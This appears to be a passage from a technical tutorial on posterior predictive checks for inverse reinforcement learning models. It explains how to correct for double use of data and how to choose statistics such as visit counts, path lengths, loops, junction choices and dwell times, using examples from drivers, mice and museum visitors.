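A statistic with a low R² may still fail to reveal a fault. For example, the share of trips that start on an even minute has an R² of zero with almost any set of features, but we are unlikely to learn much from it about a driver's reward.

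### Calculating R² for a larger model

On a real road network, an analyst can simulate perhaps 10,000 trips from the fitted model, record t(τ) and f(τ) for each, and run an ordinary linear regression. This takes little compute because the simulated trips can all come from the single best θ, so the analyst solves for only one policy. The analyst can then rank a long list of candidates by R² without looking at their observed values.

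If the trips have different origins and destinations and the check holds these fixed, the regression should use t(τ) and f(τ) minus their averages over simulated trips between the same two points. Otherwise it will mostly reflect that distant destinations require longer trips, which the fit did not have to explain.

Some statistics, such as the share of traffic on the busiest street, are not averages over trips. For these, the analyst can instead simulate whole data sets and regress T on the mean feature counts, with one data point per data set. The variance formulas still apply as long as T is roughly normally distributed.

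When transitions are random, the analyst should regress t(τ) on the trip's score instead of the raw feature counts, because the score under a maximum-likelihood fit of the causal entropy model excludes random variation in the transitions. In the example of the bridge that is sometimes closed, the score depends only on whether the driver chose the bridge. Mean trip length then has an R² of 0.15, so fitting the model weakens it only slightly as a test of the assumed closure rate. A regression on feature counts would give an R² of 1, because length is the only feature, and the analyst would wrongly discard the statistic.

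The formulas also assume that there are many trips for each reward weight and that the data outweigh the prior. Moran and colleagues show that a check can miss a bad model when there are too many parameters. They simulated 50 observations from a linear regression with 100 coefficients and fitted it with priors of varying width. With a wide prior, the model overfitted and its coefficients were far from the true ones. It still passed a posterior predictive check based on the size of the residuals, because it had adapted to those same residuals. An IRL model with a separate weight for every street or a neural network reward could have the same problem. Adding features to a regression can't lower R², so a more flexible reward leaves fewer statistics that the fit has not adapted to.

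### Correcting for the effect

The simplest correction is to divide the ordinary z-score by √((1 − R²)/(1 + R²)) and look up the p-value again. Robins and colleagues give this as an approximation to a more laborious method. In that method, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, repeats the whole fit and check on each, and finds where the p-value from the real data falls among those from the simulated data. This needs no formula for R², but in IRL each repetition means solving for many policies. Robins and colleagues suggest that reusing simulations might reduce the computation.

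The analyst can also build the correction into the statistic by subtracting β·f(τ) from t(τ). The new statistic is uncorrelated with the feature counts, so its R² is zero and the ordinary check is calibrated in large samples. In the four-route example, β is 0.35 for every two steps beyond the shortest route. The new statistic has an observed average of 0.20 − 0.35 × 0.7 = −0.045 and a fitted average of −0.1225. The gap is still 0.0775, but the replicated values now have a standard deviation of 0.023, so the z-score is 3.41 without further adjustment. The analyst should calculate β once, from the fitted model, and use the same value in every replicated data set.

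Letting the statistic depend on θ does not by itself remove the problem. Suppose T(D, θ) is the share of long trips minus the share expected at θ. At each draw, the check subtracts the same expected share from the observed and replicated values, so the larger value stays larger and the p-value is the same as for the share of long trips alone. Robins and colleagues prove that even discrepancies with an expected value of zero at every θ can be just as conservative as ordinary statistics, meaning that their p-values cluster around 0.5.

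Simulating from the single best θ, known as a plug-in check, helps somewhat. The replicated values then have variance σ²/n, and the z-score for the long route rises from 1.92 to 2.36, with a p-value of 0.018. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) explain in *Rejoinder* that ignoring uncertainty about θ can improve the check because two errors partly cancel. Double use of the data makes the observed gap too small, and ignoring uncertainty makes the replicated values too concentrated, so the gap looks larger relative to them. Robins and colleagues prove that the second error never outweighs the first in large samples. In the death-rate example from Gelman and colleagues, the plug-in check gave a larger p-value, but the best estimate was on the edge of the permitted range, which this theory does not cover.

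None of these corrections can detect a fault that leaves no gap between the observed statistic and its prediction. Suppose 42 drivers take the direct route, 46 the river, none the road and 12 the long route. The mean length is again 5.4 steps, so the fit is unchanged, and the share on the long route is 0.12 against a prediction of 0.1225. The corrected z-score is −0.11, even though the model is badly wrong about the road. Similarly, Moran and colleagues found that recalibrated posterior predictive checks still failed to reject some wrong models, because recalibration changes how the analyst reads the gap without making the check more sensitive to the fault. The remedy here is to use a different statistic, such as river minus road, which gives a z-score of 6.8.

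### Fits to summary data

Sometimes the analyst has only summaries of behaviour, such as how long a person took to complete a task, and no record of individual trajectories. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018) developed methods for fitting IRL models to such data in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*. The fit then adapts to the summary, even if the summary is not a feature of the reward.

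Suppose a survey reports only that 20% of drivers took the long route. The best-fitting p is √0.20, or 0.447, and the model predicts a share of exactly 20%. The share is therefore useless as a check here, although the analyst found a serious misfit with it when fitting the model to complete trips. Mean length has become informative, because the model predicts 5.79 steps and the observed mean will be 5.40 if the analyst later obtains the lengths of the same 100 trips.

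The ordinary check on mean length gives a z-score of −1.71, which is still too lenient because trips on the long route contribute to both numbers. If the model were right, the gap between observed and predicted mean length would have a standard deviation of 0.11 steps, about half that of the replicated means, so the corrected z-score is −3.52. The regression on feature counts does not give this correction, because the fit no longer matches those counts. Instead, the analyst can simulate data sets, refit the model to the summary of each, and calculate the standard deviation of the gap.

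The choice of summary for the fit therefore also determines which checks are possible later. An analyst with several summaries may want to leave one out of the fit and save it for checking, preferably one that would be sensitive to a fault they suspect.

### The dispute over uniform p-values

Statisticians disagree about whether the lack of calibration is a defect. Bayarri and Berger think it is. In one of their examples, they test whether normally distributed data with unknown variance have a mean of zero, using the absolute value of the sample mean as the statistic. With four observations, the posterior predictive p-value never falls below 0.12, however many standard deviations the sample mean is from zero, because a large sample mean also inflates the fitted variance, which spreads out the replicated means.

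Robins and colleagues argue more broadly that a p-value should mean the same thing in every problem. They compare an uncalibrated p-value to a temperature of 30 degrees reported without a scale, which is warm in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit. In one of their regression examples, a p-value of 0.25 is unremarkable if the statistic is uncorrelated with the fitted variable, but strong evidence against the model if the correlation is 0.99.

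Gelman reads the p-value literally and holds that it does not have to be uniform to be useful. On this view, there is nothing wrong with the ordinary check on the long route, because the fitted model does produce 20 or more long trips in about 5% of replicated data sets. A planner who wants to know whether simulated traffic will ever resemble the real traffic might want this number.

But an analyst usually runs the check to find out whether the model is wrong, and double use can hide a serious misfit. In *Comment*, Larsen and Lu (2007) discussed the same paper on hierarchical models as Evans's reply. They analysed five groups of measurements, one of which had a mean almost three times as large as the others. The ordinary posterior predictive p-value for that group's overall misfit was 0.287. When they left the group out of the fit and used the same measure of misfit, the p-value was 0.007.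 Something similar could happen in an IRL model of five drivers if one unusual driver raised the model's estimate of how much drivers vary.

Bayarri and Castellanos say that techniques giving p-values near 0.5 for an obviously wrong model are "simply bad techniques", and that passing such a check should give an analyst little confidence. They worry that people will read a p-value as if it were uniformly distributed when its distribution is concentrated around 0.5. They reject Gelman's suggestion that they want to use p-values as a strict rule for rejecting models.

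Plotting the replicated values instead of reporting a p-value doesn't avoid the issue, because the same lack of calibration makes graphical checks hard to interpret (Li and Huggins, 2022, *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*). For the long route, the histogram of replicated shares is about 1.8 times as wide as it should be, given how much the gap would vary under a correct model. The observed share therefore appears near the edge of the histogram instead of far outside it.

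Statisticians disagree even about what double use means. *Rejoinder* (2000), a response to commentaries on Bayarri and Berger's proposals, reports that Evans and Hal Stern took opposite views, and that Evans thought the only way to avoid double use was to fit and assess the model on independent parts of the data. An analyst choosing a statistic can leave this question open, because R² measures how much the fit has adapted under any definition. Gelman's reading is coherent for a single statistic, but it does not allow a fair comparison between statistics. The p-values of 0.24 for the direct route and 0.004 for the 6-step trips both describe replicated data accurately, but ranking faults by p-value would still mislead an analyst about how strong the evidence is.

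Posterior predictive p-values usually seem too cautious, but they can also reject too often. Meng (1994) proved that if θ is drawn from the prior and the data from the model, the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most 2α. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2018) shows that this chance can reach 2α, so a nominal 5% check can reject a correct model 10% of the time.

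This is possible because the posterior predictive p-value averages ideal p-values, the ones an analyst who knew θ would calculate, over the values of θ that are plausible given the data. The ideal p-values are uniform under a correct model. Averaging usually pulls p-values towards 0.5. But suppose that for 10% of data sets the ideal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Each of those data sets then has an average of 0.05, so all of them fail a 5% check, although only half of their ideal p-values are below 0.05.

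Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson's proof requires a discrepancy that depends on θ, and they suggest that statistics of the data alone may not produce every such case. For averages over many trips, the large-sample formula applies and the ordinary check is conservative. Too many false alarms are more of a concern for a complicated T(D, θ) computed from a few trips. In that case, an analyst with a proper prior can double the p-value, which by Meng's bound keeps the false-alarm rate, averaged over the prior, at or below the nominal level.

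## Choose statistics of where people go and how far they travel

A statistic needs a low R², but it also has to respond to a fault that the model might plausibly have. With route data, an analyst can look at which places people visit, how far they travel and in what order they take the streets. The table lists the main candidate statistics. The fit "uses up" a statistic when the fitted model matches it exactly or almost exactly.

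| Statistic | Fault it can reveal | Fault it misses | When the fit uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to each state | A place that people seek out or avoid for a reason missing from the reward | The order of visits | One indicator per state in the reward |
| Distance between visitation maps | Many small errors spread over the map | Where the errors are, and the order of visits | One indicator per state in the reward |
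| Mean path length | A failure of the fitting procedure | Nearly everything else | Any reward with a cost per step |
| Spread and upper tail of path length | Wandering, or a mixture of very direct and very indirect trips | Which streets the extra steps were on | Partly, because long trips also raise the mean |
| Excess over the shortest path | Inefficiency that changes with the distance to the goal | Choices between equally short paths | Its mean, if the fit matches mean length |
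| Revisits and loops | Wandering that only the model does, or searching that only people do | The reason for a loop | Partly, if loops cause much of the extra length |
| Choices at a junction | A local preference, such as avoiding a difficult turn | Dependence on earlier choices | One indicator per state and action |
| Transition pairs and turn sequences | Habit or memory | Memory that reaches further back than the sequence | A reward with an indicator for each pair or type of turn |
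| Change in route shares when a near-duplicate opens | People treating similar routes as one option | Whether a mixture of people caused the change | A separate reward for each route in each set of options |

### Visits to each place

Let N(s) be the number of visits to state s in the observed trips, and N_rep(s) the number in a replicated data set. The residual for that state is

z(s) = (N(s) − mean of N_rep(s)) / standard deviation of N_rep(s)

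In the four-route example, suppose the routes share no streets and each route counts as one state. The residuals are then the ordinary z-scores of the route shares. The road's residual of −4.81 stands out, even to an analyst who had no reason to suspect the road, because the other three are between 1 and 2.

A real network has far more states, so some residuals will be large by chance. If residuals were roughly normal, a correct model of Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments would still produce about 800 residuals beyond ±3. To account for this, the analyst can use the largest absolute residual on the map as the statistic and compare it with the largest in each replicated data set. Segments with only a few expected visits have very skewed counts, so it is better to pool them with their neighbours first.

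The pattern of residuals may suggest what the reward lacks. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022), rats and people looked for a hidden goal in the same series of mazes, and the rats spent more time along the outer edge. The models assumed that the best route is the shortest. They fitted the rats less well than the people, perhaps because rats also need to avoid predators and find somewhere safe to groom. An IRL analyst who found high residuals along every wall could add a feature to the reward for distance from the wall.

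To summarise the whole map in one number, let v(s) be the share of all observed visits that went to state s, and v_fit(s) the average share in replicated data. The distance between the maps is

D = ½ Σ |v(s) − v_fit(s)|

which is the share of visits that would have to move to make the maps agree. It is 0.21 in the four-route example. D is above zero even for a correct model, because any finite sample differs a little from its average. The replicated data sets have an average D of about 0.08, and fewer than 3 in 1,000 reach 0.21.

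Some researchers instead use the correlation between two maps, which is harder to interpret. The observed route counts have a correlation of 0.72 with the fitted ones, whereas a typical replicated data set has a correlation of about 0.95. Without that comparison, we could mistake 0.72 for a good fit, even though the model is very wrong about the road. Suzuki generated shortest-path trips by computer and reports a correlation of 0.49 between the test trips and the visitation predicted by maximum-entropy IRL, against 0.45 for a measure of how central each street is. Without the correlations for replicated trips, we can't tell whether 0.49 is a good score.

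A measure of overlap can also leave out how often people visit each place. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with reinforcement learning agents. The mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them, and the agents did the same in a simulated copy. Han and colleagues specified the agents' reward themselves, as +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught, rather than inferring it from the mice by IRL.

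A standard agent's visitation overlapped with that of the mice by only 20.9%. Han and colleagues then changed the training to give more weight to bad experiences and to penalise situations where the values of different actions varied widely. The overlap rose to 86.1%, but it only measures whether both the mice and the agent had visited a state. Per-state residuals would have shown that the mice still kept to the walls much more than the modified agent, which made more use of the centre.

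### Equal visits with different routes

Two sets of paths can visit every place equally often and still be quite different. Suppose a museum has an entrance E and three rooms, A, B and C, arranged in a ring.

| Set | First visitor | Second visitor | Visits to each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | E, A, B, C, E | E, A, B, C, E | 2 |
| Two | E, A, B, C, E | E, C, B, A, E | 2 |

Clockwise and anticlockwise paths have identical visitation maps and path lengths. A maximum-entropy model with one indicator per room gives the two directions equal probability, whatever the weights are, because both paths collect the same reward. If 20 visitors all went clockwise, the model could match every visit count exactly while giving that outcome a probability of about one in a million. The share of visitors who go clockwise is an excellent statistic here because its R² is zero.

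Studies that compare whole routes can pick up such differences. For example, *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared nine rats in a physical maze with 18 people in virtual reality. They made ten attempts at each of 25 layouts of a 10 × 10 grid, with some squares removed to block the direct way to the goal. The correlation between the time that rats and people spent in each square was 0.67, but people took more direct routes than rats, with fewer extra squares beyond the shortest path.

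de Cothi and colleagues also compared both species with three kinds of learning agent. A model-free agent learns by experience which moves pay off, a model-based agent plans the shortest route on an internal map, and a successor-representation agent learns which places tend to follow which. The researchers knew the reward, so they fitted only the learning rate and the discount factor to each individual's moves. They trained each agent on that individual's attempts at earlier layouts and simulated it 100 times on the next one.

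They compared the simulated routes with the real ones in two ways. First, they described each route by its overall directness and direction, then calculated a distance that allows for correlation between these measures. Second, they found the shortest walkable distance from every point along a real route to the simulated route, then averaged these distances.

The model-based agent came closest to people's overall success in reaching the goal, but the successor-representation agent's routes were closer to those of both species by both measures. People's routes were closer, by average distance, to the model-based agent's in the first five attempts at a layout and to the successor-representation agent's in the last five. de Cothi and colleagues conclude that overall performance is not enough to identify the agent that best fits an animal's behaviour.

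These comparisons only rank the agents, but an analyst could also use the 100 simulations to check whether any agent is close enough. The analyst could treat each simulated route in turn as if it were real and measure its average distance from the other 99 to see what distances are normal. Measuring distances in both directions would also be sensible, because otherwise a simulated route that wandered through the entire maze would have a distance of zero, since it passes through every point of the real one.

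*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used two other route measures on visitors to a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. It fitted models to 18 recorded trajectories, with 4 more for validation and 4 for testing. Average displacement error is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over time, and final displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual end points. All the visitors returned to where they had started, so a model could have a low final displacement error even if it predicted the wrong order of exhibits. Average displacement error would respond to the wrong order, but also to ordinary variation between visitors, and four test trajectories are too few to separate the two.

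*Generating geospatial trajectories with incomplete data using graph inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted way to evaluate simulated trajectories, and uses aggregate indicators instead of the similarity of individual trajectories. Aggregates are the natural choice for a posterior predictive check because a correct model reproduces the variety of routes in a population, but a simulated trip need not follow any particular real trip.

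### Path length

Let L(τ) be the number of steps in a trip. The mean of L is uninformative under any reward with a per-step penalty, but the fit only weakly constrains the variance. In the four-route example, the observed lengths have a variance of 2.44 and the fitted model predicts 1.82. Because the routes have only three different lengths, this difference is the same evidence as the shortage of 6-step trips. On a real network, however, the variance is easier to specify in advance than a particular length to count.

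Comparing only mean episode lengths would miss that the mice varied far more than the modified agent. The mice's episodes averaged 14.04 steps with a standard deviation of 10.40, and the agent's averaged 14.25 with a standard deviation of 6.24. The agreement in means was still informative here, because nobody had fitted the agent to the mice's episode lengths.

Han and colleagues removed episodes shorter than 5 steps or longer than 50 to exclude trivial failures and outliers. This was reasonable for comparing typical behaviour, but the figures therefore exclude the longest episodes. An analyst who filters the observed trips should apply the same filter to the replicated ones. The data came from eight mice, so some of the spread could reflect differences between animals.

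For the upper tail, the statistic can be the share of trips with L(τ) > c, where c is, say, the 95th percentile of the simulated lengths. Calculating this share separately for each destination helps. *Using cognitive agent-based simulation for the evaluation of indoor wayfinding systems* (2016) compares simulated travellers with people in a virtual-reality station. Both groups found the ticket counter, but the simulated travellers took much longer paths to the luggage lockers, and some never got there. The lockers were on another storey, and only a small, inconspicuous sign pointed to the stairs. Combining all the destinations would have made the difference between the groups harder to notice and explain.

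Trips between distant points are long even when drivers are efficient, so analysts often subtract the length L*(τ) of the shortest path between the same two points:

excess(τ) = L(τ) − L*(τ)

If the replicated trips keep the observed origins and destinations, L* is the same in both data sets. The mean excess then matches whenever the mean length does, so checking it adds nothing to checking mean length. Checking how the excess changes with L* is more useful. A maximum-entropy driver has some chance of a detour at every junction, so its excess grows over a long trip. If real drivers plan their long trips more carefully, the model will predict too much excess on long trips and too little on short ones, even though the average is right.

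### Revisits and loops

The number of revisits in a trip is its total number of state visits, including the starting state, minus the number of distinct states visited. Maximum-entropy models can produce more revisits than people do. Each extra time around a loop multiplies a trip's probability by a fixed factor, so even pointless circling always has some probability.

Suppose the drivers in the four-route example could also circle a 4-step block any number of times before setting off, but none of the 100 did. The fitted θ then falls from −0.31 to −0.58, and the model predicts that about 10 of the 100 trips will include at least one loop. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replicated data sets contain no loops. The model's mean trip length is still exactly 5.4 steps, because it predicts fewer trips on the longer routes, which offsets the length of the loops.

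Loops account for much of the variation in trip length here, so the share of trips with a loop has an R² of 0.52. The ordinary check therefore understates the evidence, and would understate it more on a map where nearly all long trips involve loops.

People may also loop more than the model predicts, for instance because they are lost or looking for a parking space, and the count of revisits does not distinguish these reasons. Some revisits are errors in the data. If an analyst divides a gallery into cells 0.3 metres wide, a visitor who stands near a boundary may appear to step back and forth across it. Ignoring returns that last only a moment would remove most of these errors, provided the analyst does the same for the simulated trips.

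### Choices at a junction

For a junction j and an exit a, the choice share is

C(j, a) = N(j, a) / N(j)

where N(j) is the number of arrivals at the junction and N(j, a) is how many of them left by that exit. The analyst should choose a few junctions in advance, preferably busy ones where the exits differ in something that the reward omits, such as a difficult turn.

Suppose the four routes come from two successive junctions, each offering a short branch or a detour with two extra steps. The river route takes the detour at the first junction only, the road at the second only, and the long route takes both. Of the 100 drivers, 48 took the first detour and 22 the second, while the fitted model expects 35 at each. Each share alone has an R² of 0.5 and an absolute z-score of only 2.2. The difference between the two shares is more revealing. It equals the river share minus the road share, which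 had a z-score of 3.85, but an analyst could have chosen it from the layout of the junctions without looking at the route counts.

Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, discusses predictive checks for models of choices between products or means of transport. He points out that checking overall choice shares isn't very useful for a multinomial logit model, the standard softmax model of choice, if it has a separate constant for every option but one. The fitted model then matches every observed share, as an inverse reinforcement learning model does at junctions when its reward has one indicator per state and action.

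Brathwaite's solution is to divide the choices into groups, usually about ten, according to some variable, and compare the observed and simulated shares in each group. He applied this to a survey of 4,654 households that chose between hypothetical vehicles. The log-likelihood of the data looked typical, as 52% of simulated data sets had a lower one. But the share of households choosing a sports utility vehicle varied with its price relative to income in a clearly different way than it did in the simulations. For a junction, the variable could be how much further a driver would have to go after taking the exit. The model may send the right number of drivers down a street overall but too many of those for whom it is a long detour.

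### Habit and memory

A reward that depends only on the current state leaves no room for habit. Once a driver reaches a junction, the model's probabilities for the exits depend on the junction and the destination, and the street the driver came from makes no difference. An analyst can test this by counting transition pairs, meaning two moves in a row:

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / N(i, j)

Here N(i, j) is the number of times drivers went from i to j, and N(i, j, k) is how many of those times they went on to k.

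Suppose the analyst gives each detour in the layout with two successive junctions its own cost. The refitted model matches the 48 drivers on the first detour and the 22 on the second, so it reproduces every visit count and junction share exactly, and a visitation map would show no misfit. But 20 of the 48 drivers who took the first detour also took the second (42%), compared with 2 of the other 52 (4%). The model predicts no difference between these groups at any θ, and the observed gap has a z-score of 4.6.

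Busy networks have thousands of possible pairs, and a single total can combine them:

G = 2 Σ N(i, j, k) log [ N(i, j, k) N(j) / (N(i, j) N(j, k)) ]

Here N(j) and N(j, k) include only drivers who came from somewhere else and passed through j. The logarithm compares the observed count with the count expected if the next move did not depend on the previous one. In the example, G is 23.2 for the observed data and averages about 1 across the replicated data sets. If drivers have different destinations, G will be large even if a model without memory is correct, because the street a driver came from is related to where the driver is going. Comparing G with its replicated values accounts for this, because the replicated trips have the same origins and destinations as the observed ones.

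Turn sequences can reveal another kind of memory, a tendency to keep going in the same direction. Suppose drivers travel to a point three blocks east and three blocks north on a grid of streets. There are 20 shortest paths, two of which have a single turn. A reward based on length makes all 20 equally probable, so the model predicts that drivers on a shortest path will make three turns on average and that only 10% of them will make just one. Real drivers probably make fewer turns. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* reports that people walking or playing video games tend to continue in the direction they started in, even when another move is equally good. It adds two features to the reward in an IRL model to capture people's preferences about direction. Since the 20 paths are equally long, the average number of turns among them has an R² of zero when the reward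 depends only on length.

If these checks fail, one remedy is to add the previous street or the driver's heading to the state, so that the reward can depend on it. But apparent memory can have other causes, such as differences between drivers. Some of the 100 drivers may enjoy the scenery and take every detour while others are in a hurry, in which case a model without memory could fit each driver separately.

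### When a near-duplicate route opens

The softmax form of the maximum-entropy model implies that the odds between two routes depend only on those routes:

p(τ₁) / p(τ₂) = exp(θ·(f(τ₁) − f(τ₂)))

Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is least plausible when two options are almost the same. Suppose drivers cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and half choose each. A second tunnel of the same length then opens right next to the first. Under this property, the odds between the bridge and the first tunnel stay even, so if the two tunnels are equally attractive, the model predicts that a third of drivers will use each crossing. But if drivers think of the tunnels as one option, half would still use the bridge and a quarter would use each tunnel.

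The natural statistic is the change in the bridge's share:

T = bridge share with the second tunnel open − bridge share with it closed

Suppose 100 drivers cross before the second tunnel opens and 100 cross after, with 50 using the bridge in each period, and the reward includes an indicator for the bridge. The fitted model matches the total of 100 bridge crossings but predicts 59 before the opening and 41 after. The predicted T is −0.17 and the observed T is zero, which gives a z-score of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.014. R² is zero, so no correction is needed. In real data, roadworks and seasonal closures would provide similar comparisons.

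*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same property with posterior predictive checks, but on data about food. Participants saw a target food and picked the most similar of three or four others. Some questions had the same target and differed in only one option. In one pair of questions, adding a strawberry to the options made people more likely to pick a kiwi, and adding a pear made them more likely to pick a raspberry.

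The softmax model gives each food a fixed similarity score for each target. For the discrepancy, Corrêa and colleagues used the chi-squared distance between the observed choices and those expected under the drawn scores:

T(D, θ) = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum covers every option in every question. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.041 for 19 pairs of questions designed to provoke violations, and 0.0056 for 100 sets of questions with randomly chosen foods. A classical chi-squared test, which accounts for the scores being estimated, gave much smaller p-values of 0.000015 and 0.00002. The Bayesian check was also less sensitive in simulations, where violations had to be about one and a half times as large before it rejected the model on average. The Bayesian check uses the data twice, which probably explains much of this difference.

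A mixture of people can also produce a violation. If half the drivers always take the bridge and the other half always take a tunnel, picking one at random when there are two, 50 drivers still take the bridge after the second tunnel opens. Each group satisfies the independence property but the population doesn't. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran another posterior predictive check to see whether some participants gave much less probable answers than others. The p-value was 0.03 for 148 participants and rose to 0.27 when they removed one outlier. They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and that the violations probably came from the options on offer. People are likely to differ more in their preferences about routes than in their judgements of which foods look alike, so an IRL analyst should be slower to rule out a mixture. If the data identify the drivers, the best evidence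 would be whether the same person's choices change when the second tunnel opens.

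## Choose statistics of when people act and how behaviour changes

A model may correctly predict where people go and which routes they take, but be wrong about how long they pause, when they return, or whether their behaviour changes between the start and end of the day. Statistics of timing and change can reveal these errors, but only if the data and the model retain information about time.

### What a step means

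In some models, each step lasts a fixed length of time. With ten-second steps, a museum visitor who looks at a vase for 50 seconds takes the action "stay" four times and then leaves. In other models, a step is a move to a new state, so this visitor produces the same trajectory as someone who walks straight past the vase. The four-route example uses this second kind of step, so a trip of 6 steps is 6 road segments, however long the driver waited at the lights.

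If each time step is defined as one move, the data don't record how long the agent stays in each state. Every stay lasts one step in both the observed and replicated data, so a check of stay length always passes. For *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) filmed mice in a dark maze for 7 hours, then did most of their analysis on the order in which each mouse entered the maze's 127 junctions and dead ends. An IRL model fitted to this sequence could predict how many junctions a mouse crosses before it drinks, but not how many seconds that takes.

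A semi-Markov decision process represents both the moves and their durations by giving each transition a distribution of elapsed times. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that ordinary discrete-time models leave out the durations.

### Time spent in one place

Suppose a step is a tick of the clock and the policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time. Let q be its probability of staying in a state for one more step. A dwell of d steps takes d − 1 decisions to stay and one to leave, so

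P(D = d) = qᵈ⁻¹(1 − q)

This is the geometric distribution, with mean 1/(1 − q) and standard deviation √q/(1 − q). *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) describes it as having a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of leaving at the next step is the same however long the dwell has lasted. If q is 0.8, the mean is 5 steps and the standard deviation is 4.47. One dwell in five lasts a single step, and about one in nine lasts more than ten.

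People who are reading a label or deciding which way to go don't behave like this, because they need some minimum time. Suppose a visitor stops 100 times, for 4 steps on 25 occasions, 5 steps on 50, and 6 steps on 25. A maximum-entropy model with a cost per step matches the mean of 5 exactly, with a θ of about −0.22. But the standard deviation of the visitor's dwell times is only 0.71, and the model predicts about 20 single-step dwells when the visitor made none.

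The variance of the dwell times is an obvious statistic here, but its R² is 0.50, because a few long dwells raise both the mean and the variance. We can do better. With a mean of m, a geometric distribution has a variance of m(m − 1), so the ratio

variance of dwell times / (m(m − 1))

is about 1 whatever q is, and its R² is zero. The visitor's ratio is 0.025, and the replicated ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.2. This gives a z-score of −4.9, compared with −2.8 for the variance in an ordinary check.

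Shorter time steps don't fix the model. If the analyst divides each step into ten, the mean becomes 50 short steps and the predicted standard deviation becomes 49.5, which is slightly larger in real time than before.

A time limit changes the prediction. Soft value iteration with a finite horizon gives a different policy for each amount of time remaining, so q falls as the end approaches. If the visitor has to leave within 10 steps, the model that matches a mean of 5 has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the chance of leaving rises from 13% at the first step to 100% at the tenth. The visitor would still fail the check, but by less. Time in a room made up of several states may not be geometric either. In both cases, the analyst should compare the ratio with its replicated values instead of with 1.

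Animals can be close to memoryless in one place and not in another. The mice that Rosenberg and colleagues filmed could move freely between a maze and a home cage. They left the maze at an essentially constant rate, however long they had been inside, but their rate of leaving the cage was highest just after they returned to it and fell by a factor of four over the first minute. A stationary model with two states, cage and maze, would therefore pass a check on the length of each stay in the maze but fail the same check for the cage.

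A falling rate produces too many short stays and too many long ones, so the ratio is above 1. A mixture of restless and placid mice would have the same effect, but Rosenberg and colleagues saw the rate fall in every animal. To look for this pattern, the analyst can plot, for each d, the share of stays lasting at least d steps that end at step d, and draw the same curve for each replicated data set behind it.

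### Other statistics of timing and change

| Statistic | Definition | Fault it can reveal | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell-time ratio | Variance of dwell times divided by m(m − 1) | Deliberation, if the ratio is too low | A time limit that the simulation leaves out |
| Time to first goal | Time before the first visit to the goal | People had to discover the goal | An unusual starting point |
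| Return interval | Time between successive visits to a place | A reward that needs time to recover | A long way round before coming back |
| Switch rate | Share of successive choices that differ | Habit, or alternation between options | Changing goals |
| Autocorrelation at lag k | Correlation between choices k steps apart | Changing goals, if it persists at long lags | Pooling people with different preferences |
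| Early–late difference | Average in the second half minus average in the first | Learning or fatigue | A change in the task |

### Rewards that need time to recover

Ten of the mice in the labyrinth were thirsty, and one of its dead ends had a water port. After each drop, the port gave no water for 90 seconds. A fixed reward that depends only on location cannot represent this, because it gives the port the same value one second after a drink as two minutes after.

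The interval between drinks is a poor statistic for this fault because no simulated mouse can drink early if the simulated port also follows the 90-second rule. The analyst should instead count all visits to the port, including those that produced no water.

A more direct statistic compares the mouse's choices soon after a drink with its choices later. Suppose a mouse reaches the last junction before the port 200 times on its way in. It continues to the port on 20 of the 100 visits made within 90 seconds of a drink, and on 60 of the other 100. A model with a fixed reward predicts 40% for both groups, so it explains none of the difference between them (R² = 0), which has a z-score of 5.8. The count should exclude visits where the mouse has just come from the port, because going back would require a U-turn, which mice avoid for other reasons.

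In the real labyrinth, mice generally left the port during the 90 seconds to explore or go home. But they had not learned the rule perfectly. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many later runs to the port went unrewarded because it had not yet reset.

### Changing goals

Several IRL papers have used the labyrinth data to test models in which the reward changes. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) model the mouse as switching among a few rewards, which they call intentions. The probability of a switch depends only on the current intention. They used 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and held out 20% for testing.

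Adding intentions significantly raised the log-likelihood of the held-out trajectories. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two intentions, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" and "tired". The "thirsty" policy led directly to the port, and the "tired" policy led back to the entrance. The "thirsty" intention was very probable at the start of a trajectory and gradually gave way to "tired".

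This model has a separate reward for every action in every state even with a single intention, so checks on junction choices would have revealed little misfit. The second intention must have helped by capturing how a mouse's moves depend on its earlier moves, or how trajectories differ from each other.

Switching does not solve the problem of the port, however, because in this model the chance of changing from "thirsty" to "tired" is the same whether or not the mouse has just had a drink. Return visits to the port would still be a good check on the model.

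*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the fixed switching probabilities with a small recurrent neural network, which can use the whole trajectory so far. The test log-likelihood, apparently averaged per step, rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three, which would mean that the typical probability of the mouse's actual move rose from 0.42 to 0.52. A rival model that uses the last two steps scored −0.73. The mouse makes about 2,000 decisions an hour, or around 50 in 90 seconds, so a two-step memory is far too short to keep track of the port. Recording whether the last drink was under 90 seconds ago would only double the number of states, to 254, but it requires the clock times.

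The score of −0.65 may overstate how well the model predicts moves. The network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step, so if Sheng and colleagues calculated the test score with the same input, it already contained the move being predicted. A posterior predictive check can't use that input, because the simulation has to choose an intention before it can generate a move. The analyst would need to give the network only earlier moves, and probably retrain it.

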